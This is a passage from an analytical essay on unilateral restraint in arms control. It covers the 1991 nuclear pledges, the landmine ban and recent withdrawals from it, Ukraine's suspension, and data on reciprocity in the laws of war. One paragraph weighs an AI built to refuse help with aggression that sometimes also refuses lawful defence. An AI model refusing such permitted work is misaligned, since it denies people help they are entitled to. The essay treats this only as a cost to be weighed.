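As part of his reply to Bush in October 1991, Gorbachev announced another one-year halt to nuclear testing. A year later the US Congress imposed a halt on American tests over Bush's objections, and the United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since. The same concession had failed in 1985, and its success after the Cold War had ended suggests that the circumstances mattered more than the concession itself.

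UNIDIR (2026), the UN's institute for disarmament research, compares the moratorium and the 1991 withdrawals with Nixon's renunciation of germ weapons. It considers unilateral steps quicker and more flexible than treaties and able to restart stalled diplomacy, but warns against generalising from three American and Soviet cases. All three also come from a rivalry between two nuclear powers that could each survive the other's cheating. A weaker state would take a greater risk by trying unilateral restraint.

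### Did Russia finish?

In 2000 the Russian foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, said that Russia had destroyed the promised shares of its naval, air-defence and air-force warheads and had nearly finished destroying those of its army. In 2004 an American official, Stephen Rademaker, publicly doubted that Russia had kept all its promises. The Russian foreign ministry replied that the initiatives had been goodwill gestures, not obligations. From 2020 the State Department, in its annual arms-control reports, accused Russia of keeping nuclear warheads for short-range ground-launched missiles, which both Gorbachev and Yeltsin had promised to eliminate.

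Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, because the pledges included no inspections and no agreed starting count. Independent analysts estimate that Russia now has between 1,000 and 2,000 tactical warheads. Even if the American accusation is correct, Russia has eliminated most of the tactical warheads it had in 1991, though many were ageing and it might have scrapped them anyway. It has also begun to reverse the withdrawal. In 2023 Vladimir Putin announced that Russia would station tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus, which had sent its last ones to Russia in 1992. By then Russia had invaded Ukraine, another former Soviet republic that had handed over its tactical warheads in 1992.

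The United States kept its pledges for a long time despite its doubts about Russian compliance. It dismantled its last nuclear artillery shell in 2003 and retired its stored nuclear naval cruise missiles after 2010. Its armed forces no longer wanted these weapons, just as they had no longer wanted the germ weapons Nixon gave up, and this made it easy to overlook Russian cheating.

American policy changed in 2018, when the Pentagon's review of nuclear policy proposed a new nuclear cruise missile for use at sea and offered to reconsider if Russia cut its tactical arsenal and returned to compliance with its arms control obligations. Bush had asked the Soviet Union to match his withdrawal of such weapons from ships and submarines, but he had not made the withdrawal conditional on its answer. Congress has since required the navy to have the new missile in service by 2034, and routine patrols with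 it would end Bush's pledge.

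## The landmine ban: what a treaty without the great powers changed

The 1997 Ottawa Convention, or Mine Ban Treaty, bans antipersonnel landmines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes near. The United States, Russia, China and India have never joined, so its members gave up a weapon that the largest armies kept. Members cannot make their commitment depend on what a rival does. Like the bans on gas and germ weapons, the treaty restricts a means of fighting rather than aggression itself, and armies use mines mainly to hold ground.

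Members promise not to use, make, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines "under any circumstances". They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear mined land. They may keep antivehicle mines, which a car or a tank sets off. The treaty has no inspectorate, so campaigners do most of the monitoring from public information and publish the results in a yearly report, *Landmine Monitor*.

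### Going round the consensus rule

Governments first tried to limit mines through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus, so any one of them could block a ban. In May 1996 they agreed only on restrictions, such as requiring antipersonnel mines to be detectable and those scattered from the air to self-destruct after a time.

Campaigners wanted a complete ban. Six organisations, including Human Rights Watch and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, had founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in October 1992, according to its *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025). Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, gave campaigners a way round the consensus rule. At the end of a conference in Ottawa in October 1996, he invited governments to return in December 1997 to sign a ban. Only governments that had endorsed this aim could take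 full part in the final negotiations in Oslo, and a two-thirds vote could settle disagreements.

At Oslo, the United States demanded an exception for Korea, permission to keep the antipersonnel mines it packed together with antivehicle mines, a nine-year delay for some duties, and a right to withdraw when its supreme interests were at stake. The other governments refused, and the Americans gave up on the treaty. The rest adopted the text on 18 September 1997, and 122 states signed it that December.

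In a consensus forum, any agreement would probably have had to include those exceptions, and other governments could have asked for their own. The political scientist Margarita Petrova goes further, arguing that a new norm can gain support *because* great powers oppose it, when campaigners and leading states work together to promote it. Her argument is plausible for the treaty's wording, since American absence made a ban without exceptions possible. It is harder to show that American opposition also led more states to join.

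### How norms spread

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) sets out the best-known theory of how such rules spread. It defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, such as "European state", and describes a three-stage life cycle.

A norm emerges when people whom Finnemore and Sikkink call norm entrepreneurs persuade some governments to adopt it. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, for example, saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and then campaigned for armies to treat medical staff and the wounded as neutral. Once enough states have accepted the norm, it reaches a tipping point and a norm cascade begins, in which other states adopt it quickly, often without pressure from their own citizens. These states want to look legitimate and to fit in with states like themselves, and their leaders want to be well thought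 of. In the last stage, internalisation, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it. Few governments today, for example, debate whether slavery is useful. Finnemore and Sikkink stress that many norms never reach this stage.

They tentatively suggest that the tipping point rarely comes before about a third of all states have adopted the norm, and that it also depends on which states have done so. A state is "critical" if its refusal would compromise the norm's purpose or if its moral standing sways others. A country that neither made nor used mines could not be critical in the first sense.

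Women's suffrage fits this pattern. It took more than eighty years, from 1848 to 1930, for twenty states to adopt it, but about 48 more did so in the next twenty years.

### Testing the theory on the ban

Finnemore and Sikkink used the landmine norm as one of their examples while it was still spreading. By their count, 60 states supported a ban in May 1997, and a "norm cascade", in which other states rapidly adopted the norm, followed. Later figures allow a fuller test.

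| Date | States | What they had done | Share of all states |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1997 | 60 | Supported a ban | About a third |
| December 1997 | 122 | Signed the treaty | Nearly two-thirds |
| March 1999 | 44 | Ratified by the day it came into force | Under a quarter |
| December 2017 | 164 | Joined | Over four-fifths |
| November 2026 | 162 | Remained or newly joined | Over four-fifths |

The landmine campaign took less than five years to win over 60 governments, and the number doubled in the next seven months. Part of that increase was due to scheduling. Canada had set the date of the signing ceremony more than a year earlier, so signatures would have clustered in December 1997 whether or not a tipping point had passed in May.

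The result also depends on what counts as adopting the norm. Finnemore and Sikkink write that 124 states ratified the treaty in December 1997, but the campaign records that 122 signed it. Signing commits a government to much less than ratifying, which binds it. If only ratification counts, fewer than a third of states had adopted the norm even when the treaty came into force. The theory therefore describes the spread of public support better than the spread of legal commitment.

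A more serious weakness is that the paper has no theory of why tipping happens, as it acknowledges. For any norm that spread widely, researchers can look back and find the date when it passed one-third of states. To test the threshold properly, they would also need to count the norms that reached it and then stalled.

The idea of critical states fits the landmine ban better. Britain and France, which both made mines, decided to support the treaty in mid-1997, just before the rush to sign. South Africa's support under Nelson Mandela was influential across Africa. Finnemore and Sikkink add that a cascade does not need every critical state, since this one went ahead without the United States. That is true of membership, but the treaty's purpose was to end mine warfare, and it could not do so without Russia, China and the United States. By Finnemore and Sikkink's definition, these states were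 critical because they had the mines. No state acceded between December 2017 and 2025, and those still outside included both Koreas, India, Pakistan, Israel and Iran, all of which face armed rivals.

### What states outside the treaty did

The United States refused to join the treaty but for a long time came close to complying with it. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, says that after the treaty the United States used antipersonnel mines only once, in an isolated incident in Afghanistan in 2002, made no new ones, and gave more money than any other country to clear mines laid by others. It had stopped exporting them in October 1992. In June 2022 President Biden went further and used the treaty as the standard for American conduct, promising that outside Korea the United States would not help anyone do what the Ottawa Convention prohibits.

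Biden then broke with this policy. In November and December 2024 he announced two transfers of antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, which his administration described as a "limited exception". On 2 December 2025 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, revoked the 2022 policy. His memo allows American forces to use mines anywhere in the world and lets regional commanders decide when to use "non-persistent" mines, which the treaty also bans even though they are designed to stop working after a time.

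In March 2026, during the American war with Iran, mines appeared near a village outside Shiraz. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) quotes *Landmine Monitor 2026* as finding that American forces "may have used" antivehicle mines from GATOR, a system that scatters mines from aircraft. The White House refused to comment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). The Friends Committee on National Legislation, a Quaker lobby group in Washington, points out that the treaty does not ban antivehicle mines, and calls the incident the first major American use of antitank mines since the Gulf War of 1991. Some newspapers reported that the United States had possibly used antipersonnel mines, perhaps because GATOR canisters normally hold both kinds, but the mines that researchers identified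 were antivehicle ones.

China announced in 1996 that it would stop exporting antipersonnel mines that did not meet that year's new consensus rules. The Ottawa treaty did not exist yet, so it cannot have caused this pledge. Outsiders know about Chinese exports mainly from China's own statements. *Landmine Monitor 2025* still lists China among twelve producers because China has never ruled out making more mines, but not among the four that appeared to be active: India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea. Iran was advertising antipersonnel mines for export.

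Russia has shown no restraint, laying antipersonnel mines across large parts of Ukraine since it invaded in February 2022. Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel* (2026), a French news agency report, quotes the campaign as calling this the most extensive use of mines in decades. Myanmar's army has used antipersonnel mines every year since the first *Landmine Monitor* appeared in 1999.

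The treaty has more supporters in United Nations votes than it has members. In December 2024, 173 states voted for the General Assembly's yearly resolution in favour of the treaty, 14 abstained and only Russia voted against. The treaty had 164 members at the time, so at least nine of the votes in favour came from states that had not joined. Voting for the resolution does not bind a state to anything, but it may draw some governments in, since more than a dozen countries have joined after voting for it several times.

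### The pull of the norm and the lack of need

The United States may have shown restraint because the ban made mines disreputable or because it rarely needed them, and these explanations are hard to separate. After 1991 American forces fought mostly far from home, with control of the air and a plan to keep moving, and a minefield hinders an army that wants to advance.

The timing suggests that the great powers held back on mines because they had little need for them, rather than because of the treaty. The US export moratorium began in the same month as the campaign to ban mines, five years before the treaty. The United States kept the option to use mines in Korea, where it expected to have to stop an invasion, and sent them to Ukraine when Ukraine was losing ground to Russian infantry. China has fought no major land war since the treaty, so its restraint is weak evidence that the treaty mattered.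 Russia thought it needed mines in Ukraine and used possibly millions of them, though nobody has an exact count.

The evidence for the norm lies mostly in what governments have said. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that a norm can be detected from the justifications it prompts. The United States repeatedly explained why it needed mines in Korea, and governments don't justify keeping weapons that no one objects to. Biden's "limited exception" is a later example. Even the Hegseth memo specifies mines that stop working after a time, seemingly to address the complaint that old mines kill farmers. But an explanation shows only that a government knows about the norm, and Finnemore and Sikkink separate the strength of a norm from its effect on behaviour.

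The best evidence that the norm changed conduct would be a state outside the treaty that believed it needed antipersonnel mines and still went without them. There is no clear case of this in the records of the United States, China or Russia. The norm probably strengthened restraint where it already required little military sacrifice. Without the treaty, the United States would have had less reason to go beyond its export ban and promise not to help others use mines, a promise that lasted a little over two years.

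### Casualties

The ban has had more effect on its members. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that 157 of the 162 members now say they hold no stockpile, and that 94 have finished destroying stockpiles that totaled more than 55 million mines. Since 1999, 32 members have cleared all the mined land they knew of, most recently Oman in 2025 and Croatia in 2026.

The number of casualties is nevertheless rising. *Landmine Monitor 2026* counted at least 6,929 in 2025, 10 per cent more than in 2024, including 1,955 deaths. According to The Insider, a Russian news site, the total fell from 7,093 in 2020 to about 4,700 in 2022 and has climbed ever since. Civilians made up 84 per cent of the casualties whose status was known, and half of the civilians whose age was known were children.

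These numbers are an imperfect measure of the treaty's effect because they include people hurt by unexploded shells and bombs, which the treaty does not cover, and by mines laid decades ago. In Syria, casualties rose by more than half, to 1,602, because refugees returned to contaminated land after Assad fell. Home-made mines, many of them made by armed groups that sign no treaties, hurt more people in 2024 than any other type. But casualties from factory-made antipersonnel mines tripled between 2020 and 2024, to 1,540, which is hard to explain without new use.

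Myanmar and Syria, neither of them a member, accounted for just over half of all casualties in 2025. This is consistent with the ban restraining its members but having little effect on other states, though it doesn't prove it, because states at war are also less likely to join. Members may also violate the ban. Thailand accuses Cambodia, a fellow member, of laying new mines along their disputed border.

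### Five governments leave

No state had left the treaty before 2025. On 18 March that year, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended withdrawal, and Finland's prime minister announced similar plans two weeks later.

| State | Gave notice | Left | Plans for antipersonnel mines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | None reported |
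| Latvia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Develop or acquire them |
| Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Make them, perhaps with Poland or Ukraine |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | Start making one million in 2028 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | Buy almost 15 million from Polish firms |

Poland's order alone equals more than a quarter of the mines members have destroyed since the 1990s. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Polish officials have talked of exporting mines to allies as well as laying them along the border.

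The ministers said that security in the region had "fundamentally deteriorated", and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" to defend NATO's eastern flank. Finland's prime minister conceded that his country faced no immediate military threat, but wanted to be able to prepare for one. Both argued for having the option of mines, without claiming that anyone must lay them now.

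The campaign replies first by citing what the countries' own armed forces had said shortly before. In January 2024 the commander of Latvia's armed forces, Leonīds Kalniņš, advised against withdrawal, saying that mines were of little use against mechanised infantry, that an army needs people to watch its minefields around the clock, and that better weapons were available. In December 2024 his Estonian counterpart, Andrus Merilo, told a parliamentary committee that the country could be defended without leaving the treaty. Finland's armed forces had said in 2022 that they did not consider mines a critical capability. The Finnish government reviewed the question again in early 2025 but did not publish the result.

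Tamar Gabelnick, the campaign's director, thinks the governments want to show voters that they are doing something. She asks how a mine could protect anyone from a drone. In Warsaw, Adam Ploszka of Amnesty International complained that nobody had produced data showing that antipersonnel mines had stopped Russian troops in Ukraine. He credits whole belts of obstacles with stopping them, according to *Miny przeciwpiechotne zabijają coraz więcej osób. Polska wycofała się z kluczowego traktatu* (2026), an article on the Polish defence site Portal Obronny.

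Both replies have gaps. Drones have not replaced infantry, which still has to cross ground to take it. The ministers also have better evidence than Ploszka allows, because dense Russian minefields helped to halt a Ukrainian counter-offensive in 2023. But those minefields mixed antipersonnel mines with antivehicle mines, which the treaty permits. The antipersonnel mines made it slower and deadlier for soldiers to clear a path on foot. A government would need to know how much they added to the defence before leaving the treaty, and none of the five has published an estimate.

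The withdrawals also suggest that the five states had not reached Finnemore and Sikkink's last stage, in which governments take a norm for granted. All five had voted for the yearly UN resolution and condemned Russia's mines, yet they moved from recommending withdrawal to giving notice within about five months. They had also joined the treaty late. Lithuania ratified it in 2003, Estonia and Latvia joined in the next two years, and Finland and Poland joined in 2012. States that join during a cascade to fit in with their neighbours may leave when the neighbours do.

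### Living next to a state that never joined

All five states that left the treaty border Russia, counting Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Lithuania and Poland. Their departures are weaker evidence that a restraint needs reciprocity than they seem, because Russia had never been a member and all five had joined anyway. They left after coming to believe that a Russian attack was more likely.

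A government might value membership in the treaty at 1 unit, counting the approval of allies and the safety of its own farmers, and expect to do 10 units worse in an invasion without antipersonnel mines. It should then stay in the treaty as long as it puts the chance of invasion below 10 per cent. If the mines would make a difference of only 2 units, it should stay until the chance reaches 50 per cent. The Latvian, Estonian and Finnish officers had suggested that the difference was small, so on their view even a large increase in the danger from Russia was not a good reason to leave.

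Even if Russia had joined the treaty and destroyed every mine it owned, Estonia would still have had to plan for Russian tanks and infantry, and might still have wanted mines to slow them down. Estonia needed assurance that Russia would not invade, which a Russian promise about mines could not provide. The withdrawals are therefore weak evidence that a state will keep a ban on a weapon only if its rival does too, and better evidence that fear of aggression can lead a state to abandon a restraint on a means of defence.

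Such fear does not always lead a state to withdraw. Norway also borders Russia, yet it was one of at least 22 members that expressed concern about the withdrawals. Its border is short and in the far north, so it may have less use for mines than Finland does.

Lebanon joined during war at home and in the region. Its neighbours Israel and Syria are both outside the treaty, and for two decades Lebanon had also cited the security situation as its reason for staying out. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported in May that Lebanon had deposited its accession papers on the first of that month, and the treaty came into force for it on 1 November. The campaign cites Lebanon as a counterexample to Poland and Finland. Lebanon gave up somewhat less than that comparison suggests, because it has never produced or exported antipersonnel mines and had no plan that depended on them. For Lebanon, mines were mostly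 a hazard left by others. Almost 16 square kilometres of its land are mined, and mines and other leftover explosives killed at least 167 people there between 2015 and 2024.

### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine could not leave the treaty as its neighbours did, because it was at war. Article 20 lets any member withdraw if it gives six months' notice and explains its reasons. But if the state is in an armed conflict when the six months run out, the withdrawal does not take effect until the conflict ends. Had Russia attacked Estonia in the autumn of 2025, during Estonia's notice period, Estonia would have remained bound by the treaty throughout the war.

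The rule exists because a ban on a weapon is worth little if states can drop it as soon as they want to use the weapon. But because the rule keeps members bound during a war, a government that thinks it may need mines has to leave while it is still at peace. This makes the Finnish prime minister's argument, that his country faced no immediate threat but should prepare, easier to understand.

On 18 July 2025 Ukraine told the United Nations that it had decided to "suspend the operation" of the mine ban treaty until its war with Russia ended. It could not accuse Russia of breaching the treaty, since Russia has never been bound by it. The Ukrainian parliament's draft law relied instead on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which allows a state to suspend some treaties after a "fundamental change of circumstances". Ukraine said it had accepted the ban in reliance on the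 Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it, and that Russia's invasion had removed that basis.

Human Rights Watch and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines call the suspension unlawful. The treaty has no provision for suspending it. It applies "under any circumstances", which must include war, and it forbids reservations, so a state cannot make an exception for itself after an attack. Their strongest argument is that the treaty was written for situations such as an invasion, so an invasion cannot count as a fundamental change of circumstances. Article 62 applies only to changes that the parties did not foresee.

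The campaign also cites Article 73 of the Vienna Convention, which it says prevents a state from invoking changed circumstances during an armed conflict. This overstates the article, which says only that the convention does not prejudge questions arising from the outbreak of hostilities between states. Article 73 weakens Ukraine's reliance on Article 62 but leaves the question to other law. The mine treaty's own terms, especially the delay in Article 20, are a firmer basis for the campaign's conclusion. States that wrote a rule to stop members from leaving in wartime can hardly have meant to let them suspend their duties instead.

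Ukraine's practical case is more sympathetic than its legal one. It was fighting an invader that was not bound by the treaty and used mines on a vast scale. But Ukraine had never fully complied with the treaty itself, because it missed its June 2010 deadline for destroying its old stocks. *Landmine Monitor 2026* finds that Ukraine has since made and used new antipersonnel mines, some of them 3D-printed and some dropped by drones. Ukraine chose to give a legal reason when it could have done this quietly. Finnemore and Sikkink would count that as a sign that the norm still mattered to Ukraine, though it did not stop Ukraine from using the mines.

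The treaty's members discussed Ukraine's suspension and the five withdrawals in Geneva in December 2025, but Ukraine did not attend. They concluded that no member may suspend the treaty, and asked Ukraine to keep discussing the matter with them. They expressed "regret" over the withdrawals, which New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, thought too weak. Abramson describes no penalty for any state. Donors could in principle have pressured Ukraine by withholding money for mine clearance, since it received 28 per cent of the world's total in 2025. But that would have left Ukrainian civilians living among mines that were mostly Russian.

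## The laws of war: do states comply only if the enemy does?

Most treaties work like contracts. If one party commits a serious breach, Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) lets the other suspend its own obligations or end the treaty. But a state must obey the ban on aggression and most of the rules that protect people in war whatever other states do. Political scientists have used a century of wars to test whether states actually behave that way.

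### Duties that do not depend on the enemy

The ban on aggression is a peremptory norm. Article 53 of the Vienna Convention defines such a norm as one that states as a whole accept as allowing no exceptions, and that only a later norm of the same rank can change. In 2022 the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, put the ban on aggression first on its list of such norms.

The Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility allow a wronged state to take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps meant to make the wrongdoer stop. But Article 50 rules out the threat or use of force as a countermeasure. If state B breaks an arms treaty, state A may suspend some of its duties towards B but may not attack. Even an invasion by B gives A no right to invade a third state.

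The Geneva Conventions of 1949 bind each state regardless of what its enemy does. Article 1, common to all four, commits the parties to respect the Conventions "in all circumstances". The Red Cross commentary of 1952 describes this commitment as a series of unilateral engagements, whereas the Geneva Protocol is a mutual pledge. Suspending a treaty is the usual remedy for a breach, but Article 60(5) of the Vienna Convention forbids a state to suspend provisions protecting "the human person" in humanitarian treaties because its enemy has violated them. A captured conscript should not lose a treaty's protection because his government broke it.

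Article 60(5) does not clearly cover every rule of war. Lawyers can dispute whether a ban on a weapon counts as protection of the person. This is one reason for treaties to state that they apply in all circumstances, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does.

### The reciprocity that remains

Reciprocity survives in the laws of war mainly through the belligerent reprisal, an act that would normally violate those laws but that a state commits to make its enemy stop violating them. A state may resort to one only after the enemy has committed a serious violation, and only once it has tried other means and given a warning. It must keep the reprisal proportionate, make the decision at a high level and stop once the enemy complies.

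Treaties have narrowed the lawful targets of reprisals. States banned reprisals against prisoners of war in 1929, and against the wounded and civilians in enemy hands in 1949. The First Additional Protocol of 1977 extended the ban to the enemy's civilian population and civilian property. The United States has not joined that protocol, and Britain joined in 1998 but reserved the right to respond in kind to serious and deliberate attacks on its civilians. In 2000 a trial chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal held that custom now forbids all reprisals against civilians, whereas the Red Cross's 2005 study of customary law found only a trend in that direction. Reprisals against enemy forces remain lawful where no treaty excludes them.

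In a dissertation on the Geneva Conventions, Bryan Peeler finds many other places where the law still contains expectations of reciprocity. Common Article 2, for example, binds a party towards a non-party only if the non-party accepts and applies the Conventions. This condition matters little today because every state has joined.

There is no equivalent for aggression. In 1970 the UN General Assembly declared that states have a duty to refrain from reprisals involving the use of force.

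### The argument from an existing duty

Supporters of unilateral adoption can argue from this law that state A already has a duty not to commit aggression, whether or not state B obeys the same duty. An AI that refuses to help with aggression prevents only what A has no right to do, so A cannot cite B's lack of restraint as a reason to reject its own.

This answers the objection that A would lose a legitimate option, but it doesn't settle how A should carry out its duty. A driver must obey the speed limit even if everyone else is speeding, but it doesn't follow that she must fit a device that cuts her engine at the limit, especially one that sometimes misreads the signs. Likewise, the Charter prohibits certain acts but leaves states to choose how to comply. If A's AI sometimes refuses lawful defence, the restraint goes further than the duty requires, and the harm from those refusals depends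 on how dangerous B is.

A more basic reply is that states may break even an unconditional duty. Germany had joined the 1928 pact renouncing war when it invaded Poland, and the UN Charter bound Russia when it invaded Ukraine. The humanitarian rules have also failed to restrain combatants in some recent wars. According to the announcement of a lecture by the lawyer Oona Hathaway at the American Academy in Berlin, "the law has failed" in the war between Israel and Hamas.

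### Morrow's data on a century of wars

Benvenisti points out in *War as Governance* (2013) that it is puzzling for opponents bent on destroying each other's capabilities to obey rules at all. He describes two traditional explanations, morality and self-interest. James Morrow's *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) argues for a version of the self-interest explanation, in which states make public agreements and each side then has a reason to comply because the other can retaliate. Draft chapters of his later book, *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (2009), give a fuller account of the evidence.

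Morrow and Hyeran Jo coded the wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. Each case covers one state's conduct toward one enemy on one issue, such as France's treatment of German prisoners in the First World War. They scored the gravity and frequency of violations from one to four and combined the scores into four levels of compliance. Full compliance means no reported violations, while high compliance allows minor violations or a few major ones. Low compliance means that major violations were common, and noncompliance means that the state in effect ignored the rule.

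Of the 947 cases with direct evidence, 41 per cent showed full compliance, 32 per cent high, 21 per cent low and 6 per cent none. The next table, calculated from Morrow's counts, compares each state's conduct with its enemy's.

| Enemy's compliance | Cases | State's own: full | High | Low | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 391 | 69% | 27% | 4% | 1% |
| High | 421 | 25% | 52% | 18% | 5% |
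| Low | 194 | 7% | 39% | 41% | 12% |
| None | 60 | 3% | 37% | 40% | 20% |

The two sides' compliance was within one level of each other in over 90 per cent of cases. But when the enemy ignored a rule altogether, the state did the same in only a fifth of cases, and in 40 per cent its compliance was still high or full. Some of that restraint may not be real, because where Morrow and Jo had evidence about only one side, they usually assumed that the other committed occasional violations, which counts as high compliance. The table includes more than a hundred such assumptions.

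Morrow himself thinks that restraint is rare when the other side frequently commits major violations. He lists 16 cases in which one side complied fully while the other's compliance was low or worse. In most of them, the compliant side could hardly have retaliated. North Korea, for example, had no real means of bombing the cities of the countries that were bombing it. In the five cases that concern wounded soldiers, the compliant side seems to have chosen to comply. Israel in 1973 and UN forces in Korea treated the enemy's wounded properly, though their enemies did not do the same.

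Responses were also fast. Morrow estimates that once one side had committed its first violation, the other had nearly a five-in-six chance of committing one within five days. Without that provocation, the chance of a first violation was about 15 per cent in the whole first month of a war. The difference is too large to dismiss, though the dates do not prove that the second violation was retaliation. States seem to have retaliated by breaking rules on the same issue. Morrow found little sign, for example, that they answered the mistreatment of prisoners by attacking civilians.

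### Differences between issues

The two sides' compliance matched more closely on some issues than on others. This table lists the issues from best to worst average compliance and gives the average gap between the two sides, in compliance levels.

| Issue | Gap, all pairs of enemies | Gap where at least one side violated the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | 0.24 | 1.04 |
| Armistices and ceasefires | 0.29 | 0.48 |
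| Conduct at sea | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Bombing from the air | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Cultural property | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Wounded soldiers | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Prisoners of war | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Civilians | 0.69 | 0.70 |

Chemical and biological weapons have the smallest gap in the first column because neither side used them in 79 of 102 pairs. When either side did use them, the gap was larger than for any other issue because the victim usually didn't use them in return.

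Morrow explains the ranking by who can break each rule. A soldier cannot use gas unless his commanders issue it, but any soldier with a rifle can shoot a prisoner. When one does, the enemy cannot tell whether the killing was policy or one man's crime, and may retaliate for something the other government never ordered.

Retaliation also deters less when a violation helps one side more than the other. In *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy*, Eric Posner concludes from Morrow's book that a state will break a rule that puts it at a disadvantage, even if the enemy then breaks it too. When Italy bombed Ethiopian civilians, for instance, Ethiopia had too few aircraft to retaliate.

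### Ratification and democracy

Before any adjustment, joint ratification seems to make little difference to compliance. States complied fully in 42 per cent of cases when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty and in 39 per cent of the others. Morrow then controlled for the issue, the intensity of the war, the balance of power and other factors, and used a statistical method that corrects for the effect of each side's conduct on the other's. *Modeling Minutia*, the technical supplement (Morrow 2009), reports that joint ratification roughly doubles the strength of reciprocal responses and slightly raises full compliance.

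When the enemy had not ratified a treaty, ratification made a difference only for democracies. Democracies that had ratified it still committed fewer violations than those that had not. Non-ratifying democracies had the worst record of any group, partly because they carried out most of the century's big bombing campaigns and no treaty on bombing ever came into force. Morrow infers that democracies respond to legal commitments rather than to a general sense of decency. This is encouraging for a democratic State A that writes its restraint into law, but it is of little use to an autocratic one.

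The evidence against acting alone comes from wars in which only one side had ratified. Adding the two sides' compliance levels gives a total from 2 (both comply fully) to 8 (neither complies). The average was 4.23 when one side had ratified, compared with 3.78 when both had and 3.74 when neither had. Morrow takes this to imply that "unilateral restraint is not a good thing", but the figures do not show that the state that ratified would have suffered less by refusing to. The total includes the conduct of the state that did not ratify, which may have stayed out because it already meant to break the rules.

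Germany's treatment of prisoners in the Second World War shows how hard it is to separate these causes. Chilton's *Gaming the Laws of War* contrasts the western and eastern fronts. Britain and the United States had ratified the 1929 convention on prisoners and the Soviet Union had not, and about three million Soviet prisoners died in German hands. The contrast fits Morrow's theory, but Nazi racial doctrine would explain it just as well.

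### A study that finds no effect

*Covenants Without the Sword* (Valentino, Huth and Croco, 2006) examined every war between states from 1900 to 2003 and found no evidence that states that had joined the Hague or Geneva Conventions deliberately killed fewer civilians than other states. The result was the same for democracies and for wars in which both sides had joined. Excluding the two world wars did not change it.

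Strategy and aims mattered more. States killed more civilians when they fought wars of attrition, suppressed guerrillas, sought to expand or were stuck in a long war. Valentino and colleagues conclude that states kill civilians when they expect the killing to force an early surrender or damage the enemy's war production.

The disagreement with Morrow comes partly from what each study measures. Valentino and colleagues counted deliberate civilian deaths, whereas Morrow's results cover eight issues, of which the treatment of civilians has the worst record. The lowest score on his scale is also simply noncompliance, so a state that massacres thousands can receive the same score as one that massacres a million.

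The two findings are also more compatible than they look. Morrow's main claim is that joint ratification makes states respond more strongly to the enemy's conduct. They would then show more restraint when the enemy complies and retaliate more when it does not, so the average number of deaths might barely change.

Where the studies conflict, there are reasons to be cautious about Morrow's result. His analysis includes no measure of strategy or war aims. If two enemies are stuck in a war of attrition, both may starve or bomb civilians for military reasons, and their similar conduct will look like reciprocity. One of his simpler comparisons is also misleading. On the four issues where individual soldiers have least scope to break the rules, both sides complied fully in 57 per cent of pairs where both had ratified and 37 per cent where neither had. But 80 of the 119 unratified pairs concern bombing,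 which no treaty covered. Without them, the unratified figure rises to 62 per cent and the apparent benefit of ratification disappears. Morrow's full analysis controls for which issue is involved, so his case depends on that analysis.

Neither study can show what ratification causes, because states choose which treaties to join. Morrow describes a democracy's ratification as a signal that it intends to comply. If so, some of the democracies that ratified would have complied without the treaty.

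Later research has not settled the dispute. *Restraint or Propellant?* finds that democracies were significantly more likely than other states to kill more than 50,000 civilians in a war. Chilton's survey experiment in *The Laws of War and Public Opinion* found qualified support for the idea that democracies comply when they expect reciprocity. *Third-Party Actors and the Intentional Targeting of Civilians in War* finds that states kill fewer civilians when their allies and trading partners have ratified the treaties that protect civilians. If that is right, a state may have a reason to show restraint even when its enemy shows none, because its allies and trading partners can punish it.

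### The decision to start a war

Both studies cover only conduct during war, because the treaties they test leave the rules on going to war to the UN Charter, as PRIO's *Protection of Civilians in Crisis* notes. Retaliation also works differently under the two sets of rules. A state whose prisoners are mistreated can mistreat prisoners in return, but a state that fights off an invasion is not committing the same violation as the invader.

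Morrow's supplement comes closest to addressing the question, in a short analysis of which states started wars. Relative power was by far the strongest predictor, and stronger states were more willing to attack. Democracies that had ratified the 1907 Hague Convention on the opening of hostilities started fewer wars. But the convention only required states to give warning before attacking, and Morrow counted whichever side took the first military action as the initiator, whether or not that action was lawful. He did not test whether a state was less likely to attack an enemy that had accepted the same rule.

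## Supreme emergency: exceptions that override a restraint

A supreme emergency is a threat so close and so grave that some philosophers think it excuses a state for breaking the rules of war. Their usual example is Britain's bombing of German cities in the Second World War. Britain was defending itself, so the case concerns how a state fights rather than whether it starts a war. But it shows a government loosening its restraint step by step, then failing to restore it once the danger had passed.

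### From leaflets to city centres

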